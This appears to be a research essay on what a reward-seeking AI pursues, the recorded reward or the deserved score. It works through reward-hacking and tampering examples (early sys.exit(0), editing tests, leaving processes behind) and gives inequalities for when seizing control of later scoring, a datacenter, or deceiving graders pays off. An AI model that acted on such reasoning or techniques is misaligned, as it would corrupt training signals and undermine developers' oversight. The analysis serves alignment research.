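# Recorded reward versus deserved score as the goal of a reward-seeking AI

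## How a model's work is scored, and where the record and the deserved score separate

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After a language model has learned to predict text, AI companies use reinforcement learning to teach it to write software or carry out long jobs with tools.

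A model trained this way may learn to pursue good scores, whatever its developers wanted from the task. Its goal could be either the score that ends up in the training record or the score its work deserves under the scoring standard. The two nearly always match in training, so the model's behaviour there will seldom show which one it is pursuing. They can differ when someone can still change a score after the work is finished, and the two goals then give the model different reasons for action.

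### One round of training

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the service that runs coding tasks for reinforcement learning at Amazon. Each task consists of a software repository at a fixed version, a description of a problem in it, and a set of tests. A copy of the model works on the task over many turns in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run commands and edit files. When it stops, the training system extracts a patch (the model's changes to the code), applies it in a second sandbox and runs the tests. The test results determine the reward. The system then closes both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, which adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that control its behaviour). *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the same sequence of attempts, then rewards, then an update based on both.

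The scoring rule is the procedure that turns work into a score. At Amazon it is a suite of tests, but it can also be a second model that grades the work, a panel of human raters, or some mixture. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's submissions had to pass the tests and then a check for cheating by a grading model. Any submission that the grading model classed as a successful cheat received zero.

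*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's training system for coding agents, gives a reward of 1 if the finished repository passes and 0 if it does not. Attempts and their rewards go into a data buffer, and the learner compares attempts at the same task. If a group of attempts has rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with mean m and standard deviation s, attempt i gets the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + δ)

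where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If a fault then changes one of the two stored 1s to a 0, that attempt's advantage becomes about −0.38. The update makes the attempt a little less likely to recur even though the work was good, because the quality of the work affects the update only through the stored score.

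The model normally sees none of these numbers. In Amazon's system, the reward goes to the learner and never to the agent, whose sandbox has already closed. A model can run tests while it works. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, quotes one agent telling its team leader that a test suite now stands at 36 out of 37. But that test result comes before the reward is entered in the buffer, so the model still has to infer its reward.

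Scoring can also continue after the tests finish. *Delayed scoring* is any practice in which the reward for an episode is first set, or can be revised, after the model has finished acting. Nearly all scoring of coding agents is delayed, if only slightly. In one set of 3,699 attempts, Du and colleagues measured a median verification time of 4 seconds, and about 15 minutes for the slowest 1%. Some of Amazon's experiments reran the tests when the learner was ready to use the batch. The same mechanism allows much longer delays. A developer could store a first estimate, train on it immediately, correct it a month later when the code has failed in use, and train again on the corrected score.

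### Reward-seekers and episodes

A *reward-seeker* is a model that chooses actions because it expects them to score well, whatever its developers wanted from the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that represents whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it as a means to something else, such as escaping modification.

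Saying that a model "wants" something need not imply much about its internal structure. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), treat a motivation as something that makes a model favour the actions expected to lead to a given result. They offer this as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that a network contains any part that corresponds to a motive.

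The usual definitions are also loose about what a reward-seeker seeks. Mallen's later Redwood Research essay, *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), counts as reward-seekers both models that pursue the literal reward variable and models that pursue "performing well according to the training criteria". This broad definition is fine for many purposes, but it doesn't distinguish seeking the recorded reward from seeking the deserved score.

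Both targets apply to an *episode*, a term that Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses in two senses. An "intuitive episode" is any natural unit the developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences, and it cannot extend past the end of the training run. If a model acts at time t1, collects gold coins at t5, and gets an update at t6 that depends on the coins, the incentivized episode extends at least to t5.

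The two senses can diverge in ways that are hard to foresee. Carlsmith describes a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, one would expect the agent to learn to take the point, and it does under the simplest policy-gradient algorithms. But Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that agents trained with Q-learning, another standard algorithm, sometimes learn to give, although the algorithm officially ignores later episodes.

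Mallen at Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode in this sense need not match a transcript. If developers ask a model to do a task and then confess any cheating, and they score the confession separately, the confession is its own episode. Work from many transcripts can also feed into a single reward, which would describe the team scores in *Avalon-M1*. Woodruff and Mallen, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026), add that a model might care about reward outside its own episode, such as the reward of every copy that runs on the same weights. The ordinary reward-seeker cares only about the reward that reinforces its current actions.

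Mallen's definition is more convenient for deciding which actions belong to an episode. Carlsmith's makes clearer how long afterwards the world can still affect the result, and delayed scoring lengthens that period. Suppose a model does ten minutes of work in March, and in June the developers score it again and train on the new score. The episode contains the same actions as before, but anything that changes the score between March and June can now affect the update, so the incentivized episode has grown from minutes to months.

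### The record, the deserved score and four outcomes

The *recorded reward* is the number stored for an episode and used, or usable, to update the model, including any later edits. A training system may hold several copies of a number, so the condition about updates excludes log entries that no update will ever use. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a model that seeks a high figure in the log files. If it changes only the log and not the figure the training algorithm reads, it achieves its goal, but training does nothing to reinforce that goal. If its best option is to pass the tests, both figures rise and training does reinforce the goal.

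The *deserved score* is the score the work merits under the scoring standard, whether or not anyone records it correctly. The clearest account of a motive to earn this score is Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), in which Woodruff and Mallen propose giving models a relatively harmless desire to score well. They stipulate that the score "isn't a specific number stored somewhere" and compare it to a school grade. Some students who learn that the teacher has entered too low a mark still take pride in having written what the teacher was looking for.

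A small coding task shows how the recorded reward and the deserved score can differ. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on the side effects of reward hacking, describes a task in which a model must write a function that checks whether one list contains another as a sublist. The tests are assertions, statements that stop the program with an error if they are false. Python programs also return an exit code when they end, and 0 means success. A model can exploit this by submitting a function that contains the command sys.exit(0). The program then ends with code 0 before any assertion can fail, and a scoring rule that checks only the exit code counts a pass.

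| What happens | Verdict of the scoring rule | Recorded reward | Score the developers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a function that works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model writes a script that exits early, and the test run reports success | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The function works, but a database error stores a 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The function does not work, and someone later edits the stored 0 to a 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

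The early exit is a standard example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the scoring rule without doing what the developers intended. As the table shows, the rule gives the early exit a 1 when run exactly as written. A model that aims for the deserved score therefore has as much reason to use the trick as a model that aims for the recorded reward, and an observer can't tell from the hack which goal the model has.

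A hack may not show that the model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks difficult tests as "skip" out of habit, without any thought of reward. Woodruff and Mallen make the same point about a model that always tries sys.exit(). Mallen's follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), lists several motives that could explain the same hack, including a wish for apparent success and a long-term aim that good scores happen to serve.

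The recorded reward differs from the deserved score only after the database error and the later edit. After the database error, a model that seeks the recorded reward has lost something, but a model that seeks the deserved score has already achieved its goal. The edit achieves the first model's goal but not the second's, because the failed function now has a 1 in the record but still deserves a 0. This assumes that the scoring standard is the rule as it actually ran. If the standard is what the developers meant, the early exit also deserves a 0.

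Faulty scoring is common, but most of it doesn't make the recorded reward differ from the deserved score. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from a well-known coding benchmark had tests that reject correct solutions. A correct solution to such a task gets a 0 under the scoring rule and the same 0 in the record, even though the developers would have wanted a 1. In other cases, the deserved score itself is unclear. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-good patches under different conditions, 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the tests had no internet access. The rule gives no single verdict on those patches until someone decides how it should be run.

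Errors more like the database fault do occur. Du and colleagues list repositories that never finished building among the faults that stop reward from reflecting behaviour, and their system now reports these as setup failures instead of giving the model a zero. It also excludes attempts that failed for technical reasons from the weight update. At Amazon, an early version of the sandbox software could report a failed command as successful when a status message arrived in pieces, and the records do not show how often this happened. Faults like these presumably affect a small share of scores, since developers look for them.

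### Hacking and tampering

*Reward tampering* means changing the scoring rule, its inputs or the stored reward, rather than producing work that the rule scores highly. The early exit is hacking but not tampering, because the model doesn't change the tests, the way their result is read or the stored number.

The training logs of coding agents contain both hacking and tampering. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found agents reading the repository's version history, which can contain the answer, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. This is hacking, because the agent submits a passing patch that it didn't work out itself. They also found agents editing the test files, at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, which is tampering because it changes the scoring rule. Amazon's engineers found a subtler version, where an agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. Their system now leaves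 such files out of the patch and restores the official tests before grading.

The boundary is somewhat fuzzy. One could argue that a script that shuts down the test process has interfered with the scoring, even though it was submitted in the ordinary way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects examples of reward hacking, draws a different line, between those that exploit a flawed reward signal and those that exploit gaps in the learning environment, and acknowledges that it is also fuzzy because the reward signal and the environment together specify the task.

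The later edit in the table is a clearer case, but whether it is tampering depends on who made it. If the model got into the database and changed the entry, it tampered with its reward. If an engineer changed the entry by mistake, the model did nothing wrong. The recorded reward is 1 either way, so the two outcomes are equally good for a model that cares only about the record. Such a model therefore has a reason to care who will control the entry later.

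## Why an agent that values the record gains from controlling later scoring

A model that wants only the reward for its current episode can seem fairly safe because it has so little time to do anything drastic. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* says that an AI has a reason to take over only if it has time to succeed and then use its new power to get what it wants. For example, taking over the world doesn't help an AI fetch a coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

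Mallen at Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to reward-seekers. A model that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to have disempowered humanity by then. Mallen sees more risk if the model treats its whole deployment as one long episode, since it might then have enough actions to take over before the reward comes.

Delayed scoring weakens the reassurance. When the score follows the work within seconds, the model runs out of actions at about the same time as its reward becomes final. If developers may rescore March's work in June, the model runs out of actions in March, but its reward can still change. Similarly, a student who has handed in an exam can't add to her answers, but she could still gain if a friend took over the marking before the grades became final.

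### What the agent stands to gain

Suppose a model's only goal is a high final value in the record, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it only does the work, the expected final value is h. While doing the work, it can also try to gain control of later scoring, which would let it decide the final value. The attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability q, the record is still open when the attempt succeeds or fails. Trying lowers the model's payoff by c, in units of reward.

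If the record is open, the model gets a 1 if the attempt succeeds, and if it fails, the developers find out and enter a 0. A closed record stays at h either way, so a model that values only the record loses nothing if the developers catch it after that. The last column below gives d, the score the finished work deserves.

| Outcome of the attempt | Chance | Recorded reward | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
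| Success, record still open | qp | 1 | d |
| Failure, record still open | q(1 − p) | 0 | d |
| Record already closed | 1 − q | h | d |

The expected payoff from trying is therefore qp + (1 − q)h − c, and the payoff from not trying is h. Subtracting one from the other shows that trying pays when

q(p − h) > c

Suppose a model expects 0.6 from honest work and has an 80% chance of gaining control if it tries. There is a 10% chance that the record will still be open by then, and trying reduces the model's payoff by 0.01. The expected gain before that reduction is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.02, so trying raises the expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.61. A model that only maximises its record would try even for this small gain. With the other numbers unchanged, trying is worthwhile whenever the record has more than a 5% chance of still being open.

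Now let h be 0.99. The left side becomes 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.99) = −0.019, and subtracting the cost of 0.01 leaves the model worse off by 0.029. It already expects nearly everything it wants, so an attempt mainly puts that at risk. A better chance of success wouldn't make the attempt worthwhile, because even certain control over a record that was certain to be open would add only 0.01, which is no more than the cost. Satiation relies on the same arithmetic.

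The value of h varies from task to task. A model might expect 0.99 on a routine bug fix and 0.2 on a job it probably can't do. On the harder job, the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, six times the cost. The model could then leave the record alone on nearly all its tasks and risk tampering only on the few it expects to fail.

The inequality assumes that the attempt doesn't spoil the work, and the result depends strongly on this assumption. If the attempt takes up the whole episode, a closed record shows 0 instead of h. In the first example, trying then yields only 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.07, against 0.6 for honest work. The chance that the record is still open would have to exceed about 76% for trying to do better than honest work.

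A model that values the deserved score gets d in every row of the table, so it gains nothing from control at any p or q, and trying only lowers its payoff by c. This holds as long as d depends only on the finished work and the scoring standard, since changing the record later alters neither.

A real model may well value both the recorded reward and the deserved score. If it weights them equally, control is worth half as much to it as to a model that values only the record. In the first example, the gain falls from 0.02 to 0.01, which equals what the model gives up to gain control.

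### Cotra's argument about edited rewards

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a powerful model on many kinds of task, from software development to writing novels. In the comments, a reader doubted that such a model would try to take over, because a takeover plan would go against much of what the model had learned to want, such as making people happy and avoiding things they would dislike in retrospect.

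Cotra replied that these constraints could loosen if the company kept correcting old rewards. Long after rewarding an action, the developers may discover something nefarious, or just learn more about whether the plan was good, and realise that the reward should have been different. The obvious response is to change the reward and run the weight update again. If this is the company's policy, training favours actions whose reward is high after all the edits, however late they come.

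A model that understood this would accept a low reward now if it thought a high one would probably replace it later. Cotra acknowledged that this has a benefit, because the model has a reason not to fool the person reviewing its work now if more careful auditors will review it later. But the model could also take a series of low-scoring actions to gain control of the datacenter, and then raise its own rewards for that episode.

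In this scenario the model gives up its honest score, so it needs a 76% chance that the record will stay open, rather than 5%, on the numbers above. The policy Cotra describes could well provide that chance. Elsewhere in the comments she called retroactive editing "pretty default", even for episodes of about an hour. She expected developers to want it because it would make the model better at long-range planning, and they could train on a first estimate without losing speed. Another reader replied that caring about outcomes months away sounded fairly close to what a major danger would require.

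The commenter who had raised the original doubt agreed that people do correct their earlier judgements in this way, and that a model that valued reward for its own sake would behave as Cotra described. But the essay had argued that a model would seek control even if it wasn't motivated to maximise reward. The commenter argued that a model that had instead come to value the things human approval tracks, such as people not getting hurt, would place no value on edits to its old rewards.

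This seems right to me as far as it goes.

The commenter's model has a goal other than the deserved score, but editing the record doesn't advance that goal either. If someone has been hurt, changing a stored 0 to a 1 doesn't undo the harm.

Cotra answered that the model needn't value reward for its own sake. It could want anything that reward leads to, such as more copies of itself, or some long-term goal that requires it to be around to steer events. The commenter accepted that late edits could teach a model to value things over a longer period, but still thought it might value a long-term version of "make humans smile more".

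Cotra's reply gives more kinds of models a reason to want control, but it makes the record less important to the argument. A model that wants more copies of itself cares about reward only as a means. Once it controlled the datacenter, it could make the copies directly, without editing any old scores. A model that wants the recorded reward would still have to edit them, because the recorded reward is its goal.

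Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay consider smaller attempts to control reward than seizing a datacenter. The company's servers generate and store the reward, so a security flaw or a bribed employee might be enough to let a model change it. Cotra is unsure how often a model would try this in training, partly because developers who found out later would probably give it a large negative reward. A model that cares about short-term reward might try anyway, while one that cares about something longer-term might hold back.

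A penalty of this kind can remove the gain from trying to control later scoring. If failure on an open record brings −1 instead of 0, the expected reward in the first example is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, the same as for honest work. But if the chance of success is 95%, the expected reward is 0.9, and the attempt is again better than honest work. Developers also face a trade-off, because they can impose a late penalty only while the record is open, and an open record gives the agent a reason to seek control.

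### When a record closes

The value of q depends on which number the agent cares about. It might want the number that the training algorithm reads when it updates the weights. Mallen at Redwood Research describes a model of this kind, which would use a bug to overwrite that number even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low. If the algorithm reads the number only once, the record closes at that update, which could come soon after the work ends because tests often finish within seconds. An attempt that took months would then have a q close to zero, and the original reassurance would hold.

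If the developers return to old episodes, an episode's record becomes final at the last update that uses it. That update is also the latest point at which Carlsmith's incentivized episode can end. A model would have to guess how long its developers will keep returning to old episodes.

An agent could instead want the last value anyone ever stores, whether or not an update uses it. Its record can be edited for as long as the database exists, so q is close to 1. In the first example, this raises the gain from 0.02 to about 0.20, before subtracting the cost. But training would never directly reward a model for caring about such an edit, as with a figure that appears only in the log files.

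Success might also reopen a closed record. Whoever controls the training system can run another update on any old episode whose transcript survives. The chance that the record is open would then be higher after success than after failure. Writing qₛ for the chance after success and q_f for the chance after failure, the net gain becomes

p·qₛ(1 − h) − (1 − p)·q_f·h − c

If the two chances are equal, this reduces to q(p − h) − c. If success always reopens the record (qₛ = 1) and q_f stays at 0.1, the net gain in the first example rises from 0.01 to about 0.30. For the model with h = 0.99, it is still about −0.02, because the model has so little left to gain. The size of the incentive therefore depends heavily on whether the agent would count a reopened record as its own reward.

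Deleting transcripts would make it harder to reopen past scores. Mallen at Redwood Research suggests this for a model that monitors another copy of itself, since the monitored copy might promise to reward the monitor after a takeover. Developers could configure the monitoring software not to keep the monitor's transcripts. They would lose little, because they could run the monitor again on the same case and train on the new transcript. Mallen adds that an AI in power might find other ways to reward the monitor, though these would take more computing, and is unsure how the monitor would weigh them.

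A record can also remain open when its database entry hasn't changed. Cotra pointed out in the same exchange that developers who discover a problem and train against the old action are doing much the same thing as editing that action's reward.

Developers can give some long-range feedback without keeping the record open. Carlsmith considers a supervisor who predicts, soon after an action, how many gold coins the action will eventually bring, and rewards the model according to that prediction. He doesn't count the predicted coins as part of the incentivized episode, because they haven't yet affected anything when the update happens. A model scored this way has a reason to do work that looks good for the long run, but it gains nothing from controlling later scoring unless someone reopens the record.

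### Caring about a distant date

Even if the record can still be changed, the agent has no incentive to control later scoring unless it cares about its reward at the time it would gain control. An agent can care only about the reward for its own actions and still care what that reward is a year later. Mallen at Redwood Research speculates that a patient reward-seeker of this kind might behave much like a schemer, a model that games its training for the sake of long-term goals. It would expect future AIs to take over and reward it retroactively for having helped.

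Suppose an impatient agent halves the value of a change in its record for every month it has to wait. The gain of 0.02 in the first example falls to 0.01 after one month, which only just offsets what the agent gives up, and to about 0.0003 after six months. This agent therefore has little more to gain from a record that stays open for years than from one that closes in the spring.

No discount rate is obviously more likely than another. If scores nearly always arrive within minutes, a patient model and an impatient one do equally well, although regular late regrading could favour the patient one. Mallen is similarly undecided about monitoring models, which may have reason to believe that a successful takeover would bring them a reward but may be too short-sighted to care.

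### Who makes the edit

In Cotra's scenario, the episode is still running when the model seizes the datacenter, so the model can raise its own score. A model that worked for ten minutes in March can't raise its score itself in June. It would have to leave behind a program that survived until then, or rely on a later copy of itself, another AI or a person to change the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also raises the possibility of incentives from outside the AI project.

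An agent that relies on someone else for its reward needs a reason to expect it. Mallen at Redwood Research compares a related problem, in which a model chooses each action for that action's own reward, to a puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the driver expects him to pay on reaching town. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying because he has already had his lift. Similarly, an AI that has just taken control gains nothing by rewarding earlier work that helped it. Mallen notes that reinforcement learning should in theory favour agents that withhold the payment or reward in such cases, because they consider only what their choice will now cause.

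Here, however, rewarding the earlier helpers would take almost no effort. Mallen thinks that even a slight regard for them, or a rough habit of honouring deals that are easy to fulfil and very beneficial, would be enough reason to do it. Language models also usually receive a single reward for a whole episode, so one edit to that reward would cover every action in the episode.

The chance of payment still matters in the first example, where the margin is thin. Suppose that whoever gains control raises the record to 1 with probability b and otherwise leaves it at h. The gain before the cost is then

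q[pb(1 − h) − (1 − p)h]

If b is one half, this comes to 0.1 × (0.16 − 0.12) = 0.004, which is less than the 0.01 the agent loses by trying. The agent would need to be about 69% sure of payment for trying to be worthwhile.

The inequality also assumes that nobody will raise the record unless this agent tries. If agents in many episodes could contribute to the same takeover, and the winner would reward each one whether or not it helped, each does best to let the others take the risk. The winner could try to reward each agent according to its contribution, but Mallen warns that the winner's judgements might be quite flawed, which would leave agents some temptation to hold back.

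## Whether an agent that values the deserved score would also want control

The deserved score depends on both the work and the standard used to judge it. A model that values this score seems to have no use for control over the record, because editing the record in June doesn't change how good its work was in March. But people can also change the standard, and whether the model would want that depends on which standard it has in mind.

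The standard could be the *original rule*, the scoring rule in force when the model did the work. It could be the *latest rule*, the rule in force when someone asks what the work deserves. Or it could be the *ideal verdict*, the score that a careful and fully informed grader would give.

Suppose a model writes a function in March that reads dates, and its score is the share of ten tests that the function passes. It passes six, so the stored score is 0.6. Two of the four failures come from faulty tests that reject correct output, so a careful grader would give the function 0.8. In June, either the developers repair the two faulty tests, or someone who wants the function to score well deletes all four tests it failed. In both cases, nobody changes the stored score.

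| Score of the March function | In March | If developers repair two tests | If someone deletes four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Original rule | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Latest rule | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ideal verdict | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Deleting the tests helps only a model that values its score under the latest rule. That model is hardly safer than one that values the recorded reward, and may be less safe. Changes to a record stop counting after the last update that uses it, but the latest rule can change at any time, and that affects the score even if nobody reruns the tests. One edit to a shared test suite also raises the score of all the work the suite covers, so models in many separate episodes could gain from it.

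In Redwood Research's account of a harmless wish to score well, the model goes by "what it believes to be the current scoring function", which could mean the function in force when the model did the work or the one in force when someone asks. The model also cares only about scoring that the developers approve, so it would gain nothing from an outsider's rewrite of the rule. But a model that values the latest rule could still gain by persuading the developers to adopt an easier one.

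### Judging the future by the present rule

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical account of how an agent could hold its standard fixed. Their agent acts over a series of time steps. At step t the world is in state Sₜ, the rule in force has settings Θₜ, and the agent receives the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ). A standard agent choosing at step k looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

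Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over all later steps t

The agent can raise this total by bringing about better states, or by changing the settings so that ordinary states earn more. *Reward-function tampering* means improperly influencing the rule, including its source code, its output and the feedback developers use to update it. *Input tampering* means corrupting the information the rule receives about the world, without changing the rule itself.

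In the running example, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, so each diamond there should count +1 and each rock −1. But the agent can flip the sign of either value by stepping on a particular tile. A standard agent does best by setting both values to +1 and pushing everything into the goal area.

The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes one index in the sum. At step k the agent now maximises

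Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over all later steps t

The agent still predicts the states each plan would bring about. But it scores all of them by the rule it has when it chooses, including states that come after the plan has changed the rule.

Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the settings are correct. If the agent pushes in only the diamond, the final layout is worth 1. If it first flips the rock setting and then pushes in all three objects, a standard agent counts the final layout as 3. An agent that judges by its present rule counts it as 1 − 2 = −1, so it does better by pushing in only the diamond. The agent also can't change Θₖ, because those settings were already in place when it chose.

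This design matches the original rule. A model that judges its March work by the March tests gains nothing from rewriting the tests in June, because the June tests don't count toward the total it tries to maximize. Everitt and colleagues call the design "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function), where "current" refers to the time when the agent chooses, not the time when someone later asks about the score.

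The latest rule matches a design that an earlier paper warns against. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function, the formula by which it values outcomes, with one that always returns 1. If the agent judges the future by the function it will have then, this is a perfect result, and it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. The paper proves that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that rewrites itself only when its present function shows a strict gain.

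An agent that judges futures by its present rule may still want to change future rules if the present rule refers to them. For example, an agent whose rule is "the work should pass whatever tests are installed" could apply that rule unchanged to every future it considers and still want to delete the hard tests, because the work would then pass. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward for a state doesn't depend on the rule in force at that time. They also assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can read the rule, because an agent might change its rule to convince them that it will cooperate.

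### Protecting the rule, and learning what it should be

Holding the standard fixed can give the agent a different reason to want control. Its later actions will follow whatever rule is in force by then, so if it looks ahead, it may try to keep the rule from changing. Suppose the settings in the grid wrongly reward rocks at first, and walking past the user corrects them. An agent that judges by its present rule and foresees the effect of the correction will avoid the user and gather rocks.

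Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with one that plans as if its present rule would govern all its later actions. The second agent has no incentive to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also won't protect the rule from accidents.

A language model that values the deserved score has an incentive to block changes to the tests only while it has work left to do. If developers revise the tests halfway through a week-long job, a model that judges the whole week's work by Monday's tests has a reason to resist. After it submits the work, new tests can't change what it did or the score the work deserves under the old tests. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent has an incentive to modify a human process that stands between it and its goal, but no such process remains once this model has submitted its work.

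The ideal verdict corresponds to a design that Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended rule, which it can't observe or alter, and treats what users tell it as evidence about that rule. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a related agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function. Their agent also needs a constraint on its actions to remove the incentive to seize the signal, an act for which *wireheading* is an older name.

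In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user's correction goes to the user as soon as it can, and it ignores sources it doesn't trust. Tampering with the evidence would only mislead it about its own goal. But it wants more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. It could also dismiss a genuine correction if its designers gave it wrong assumptions about how what users say relates to what they want. A model that values the ideal verdict has the same interest in finding out what a careful grader would want, but only until it submits its work. After that, finding out more would tell it what verdict the work deserved but wouldn't change that verdict.

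These results show what follows if an agent maximises an objective someone has written down. Everitt and colleagues set aside whether a trained model would adopt that objective, so the results don't show how likely that is.

### Corrupting what the rule receives

A fixed rule can still give the wrong answer if its input is false. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, and the rule calculates the reward from that same view, based on how many diamonds it shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area. Judging by the present rule doesn't prevent this, because the doctored view earns the maximum reward under that rule.

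The agent has one reason to hold back, since it needs a clear view to plan its own actions. That reason disappears if the rule has a separate camera. Coding agents are closer to the separate-camera case. Their tests often run in a different sandbox after the agent has stopped, so false information there wouldn't interfere with the agent's work.

Whether input tampering raises the deserved score under the original rule depends on which inputs the model takes that rule to apply to. Tampering raises the score if the work deserves whatever the March rule returns on the inputs actually provided, but not if the work deserves what the rule would return on accurate inputs. If the deserved score is instead the ideal verdict, then by definition tampering can't raise it, because a fully informed grader knows about the pictures on the lens.

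Delayed scoring gives the model more time to tamper. If tests run seconds after the model stops, it has to do any tampering while it works. But if the developers wait until June and score the function from three months of crash reports, a program the model left behind could alter those reports as they come in.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is a rule that uses the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and rewards only a course of action known to complete the task. This works in principle, but anyone who could write such a rule could usually program the right actions directly. The second, from Hibbard, is to apply the rule to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens still knows that the square is empty. This remedy needs a rule that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly,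 and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. For a coding model, the nearest equivalent would be wanting code that it believes works, whatever the test results.

Neither remedy fixes a bad scoring standard. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that keeping the agent from controlling its reward signal prevents tampering, but that hacks like the early exit call for a better task specification.

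### Doing better work with more resources

Better work deserves a higher score under all three standards, so a model has a reason to acquire whatever would improve its work. This might be more computing time, private data, help from other models or protection from interruption. Suppose a model expects to deserve 0.6 with its current computing budget and 0.9 with ten times as much. The extra computing would raise its deserved score by 0.3, far more than the 0.02 gain from controlling the record in the earlier example. If the model takes the computing without permission, its developers have a control problem regardless of how the work is later scored.

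Valuing the deserved score may discourage an agent from seeking control if the ideal grader cares about methods. A careful grader might give a patch a 0 after learning that the model broke into a server, whereas a test suite would give the patch the same score however the model produced it.

This incentive depends on how long the work lasts and how much the model can do in that time. Delayed scoring doesn't affect it, because extra resources stop helping once the model submits its work. Mallen of Redwood Research argues that a sufficiently capable model might disempower people even for a goal they could easily satisfy, because force could be more reliable than trusting them to provide what it wants. But he has some doubt that a goal confined to one episode would directly motivate taking over the world. For a model that values its score under the original rule, the argument applies only before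 submission. After that, people can still refuse to record a good score, but this doesn't change the score the work deserves.

Some standards, however, count events that happen after the work is finished. Suppose the original rule scores a program by how many days it runs without crashing between March and June. The rule is fixed in March, but the score still depends on what happens afterward, so the model could gain from anything that keeps the program running. It might leave behind a process that restarts the server, or one that blocks users whose requests could cause a crash. An informed grader would probably disregard crash-free days achieved by blocking users, but a rule that only counts days would include them. This incentive does depend on delayed scoring, since a rule can't count events that haven't happened yet.

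### Wanting the verdict, or wanting recognition

A model might also value the grader's verdict itself. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to assign a high score to its behaviour. This goal differs from valuing the record, because a database error after the verdict would not matter to the AI, and from valuing the deserved score, because a mistaken high verdict would satisfy it as much as a correct one.

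While the grader is still deciding, such a model can gain by hiding flaws, making false claims about its tests or pressuring the grader. The inequality for the record applies to it with q = 1. Once the grader has decided, the model gains nothing more unless it also cares about regrading.

A model that values the original rule can end up in the same position if the rule is a grader's judgement. Suppose the March rule was "the score that this panel of human raters gives". If the model takes this to mean the score the raters actually give, deceiving them raises the score its work deserves. If the model takes it to mean the score they would give if they knew all the facts, it is close to valuing the ideal verdict, and deceiving them doesn't help.

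Even when scoring happens within seconds, a false statement in the submission can mislead a grading model. A delay of months gives the agent more opportunities to influence the grader, but it also gives the grader more time to discover the truth.

A model could instead want its good work to get the credit it deserves. Redwood's student takes pride in good work even when the teacher enters too low a mark, but another student might ask the teacher to correct it. If r is the recorded reward and d the deserved score, one way to write this second student's payoff is

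d − w·|r − d|

where w is how much a mismatch matters to her. Control over the record is then worth at most w times the average size of the errors in it. If w is 0.5 and the average error is 0.02, perfect control is worth 0.01, no more than the attempt cost in the earlier example. A model with this payoff would also correct an entry that was too high.

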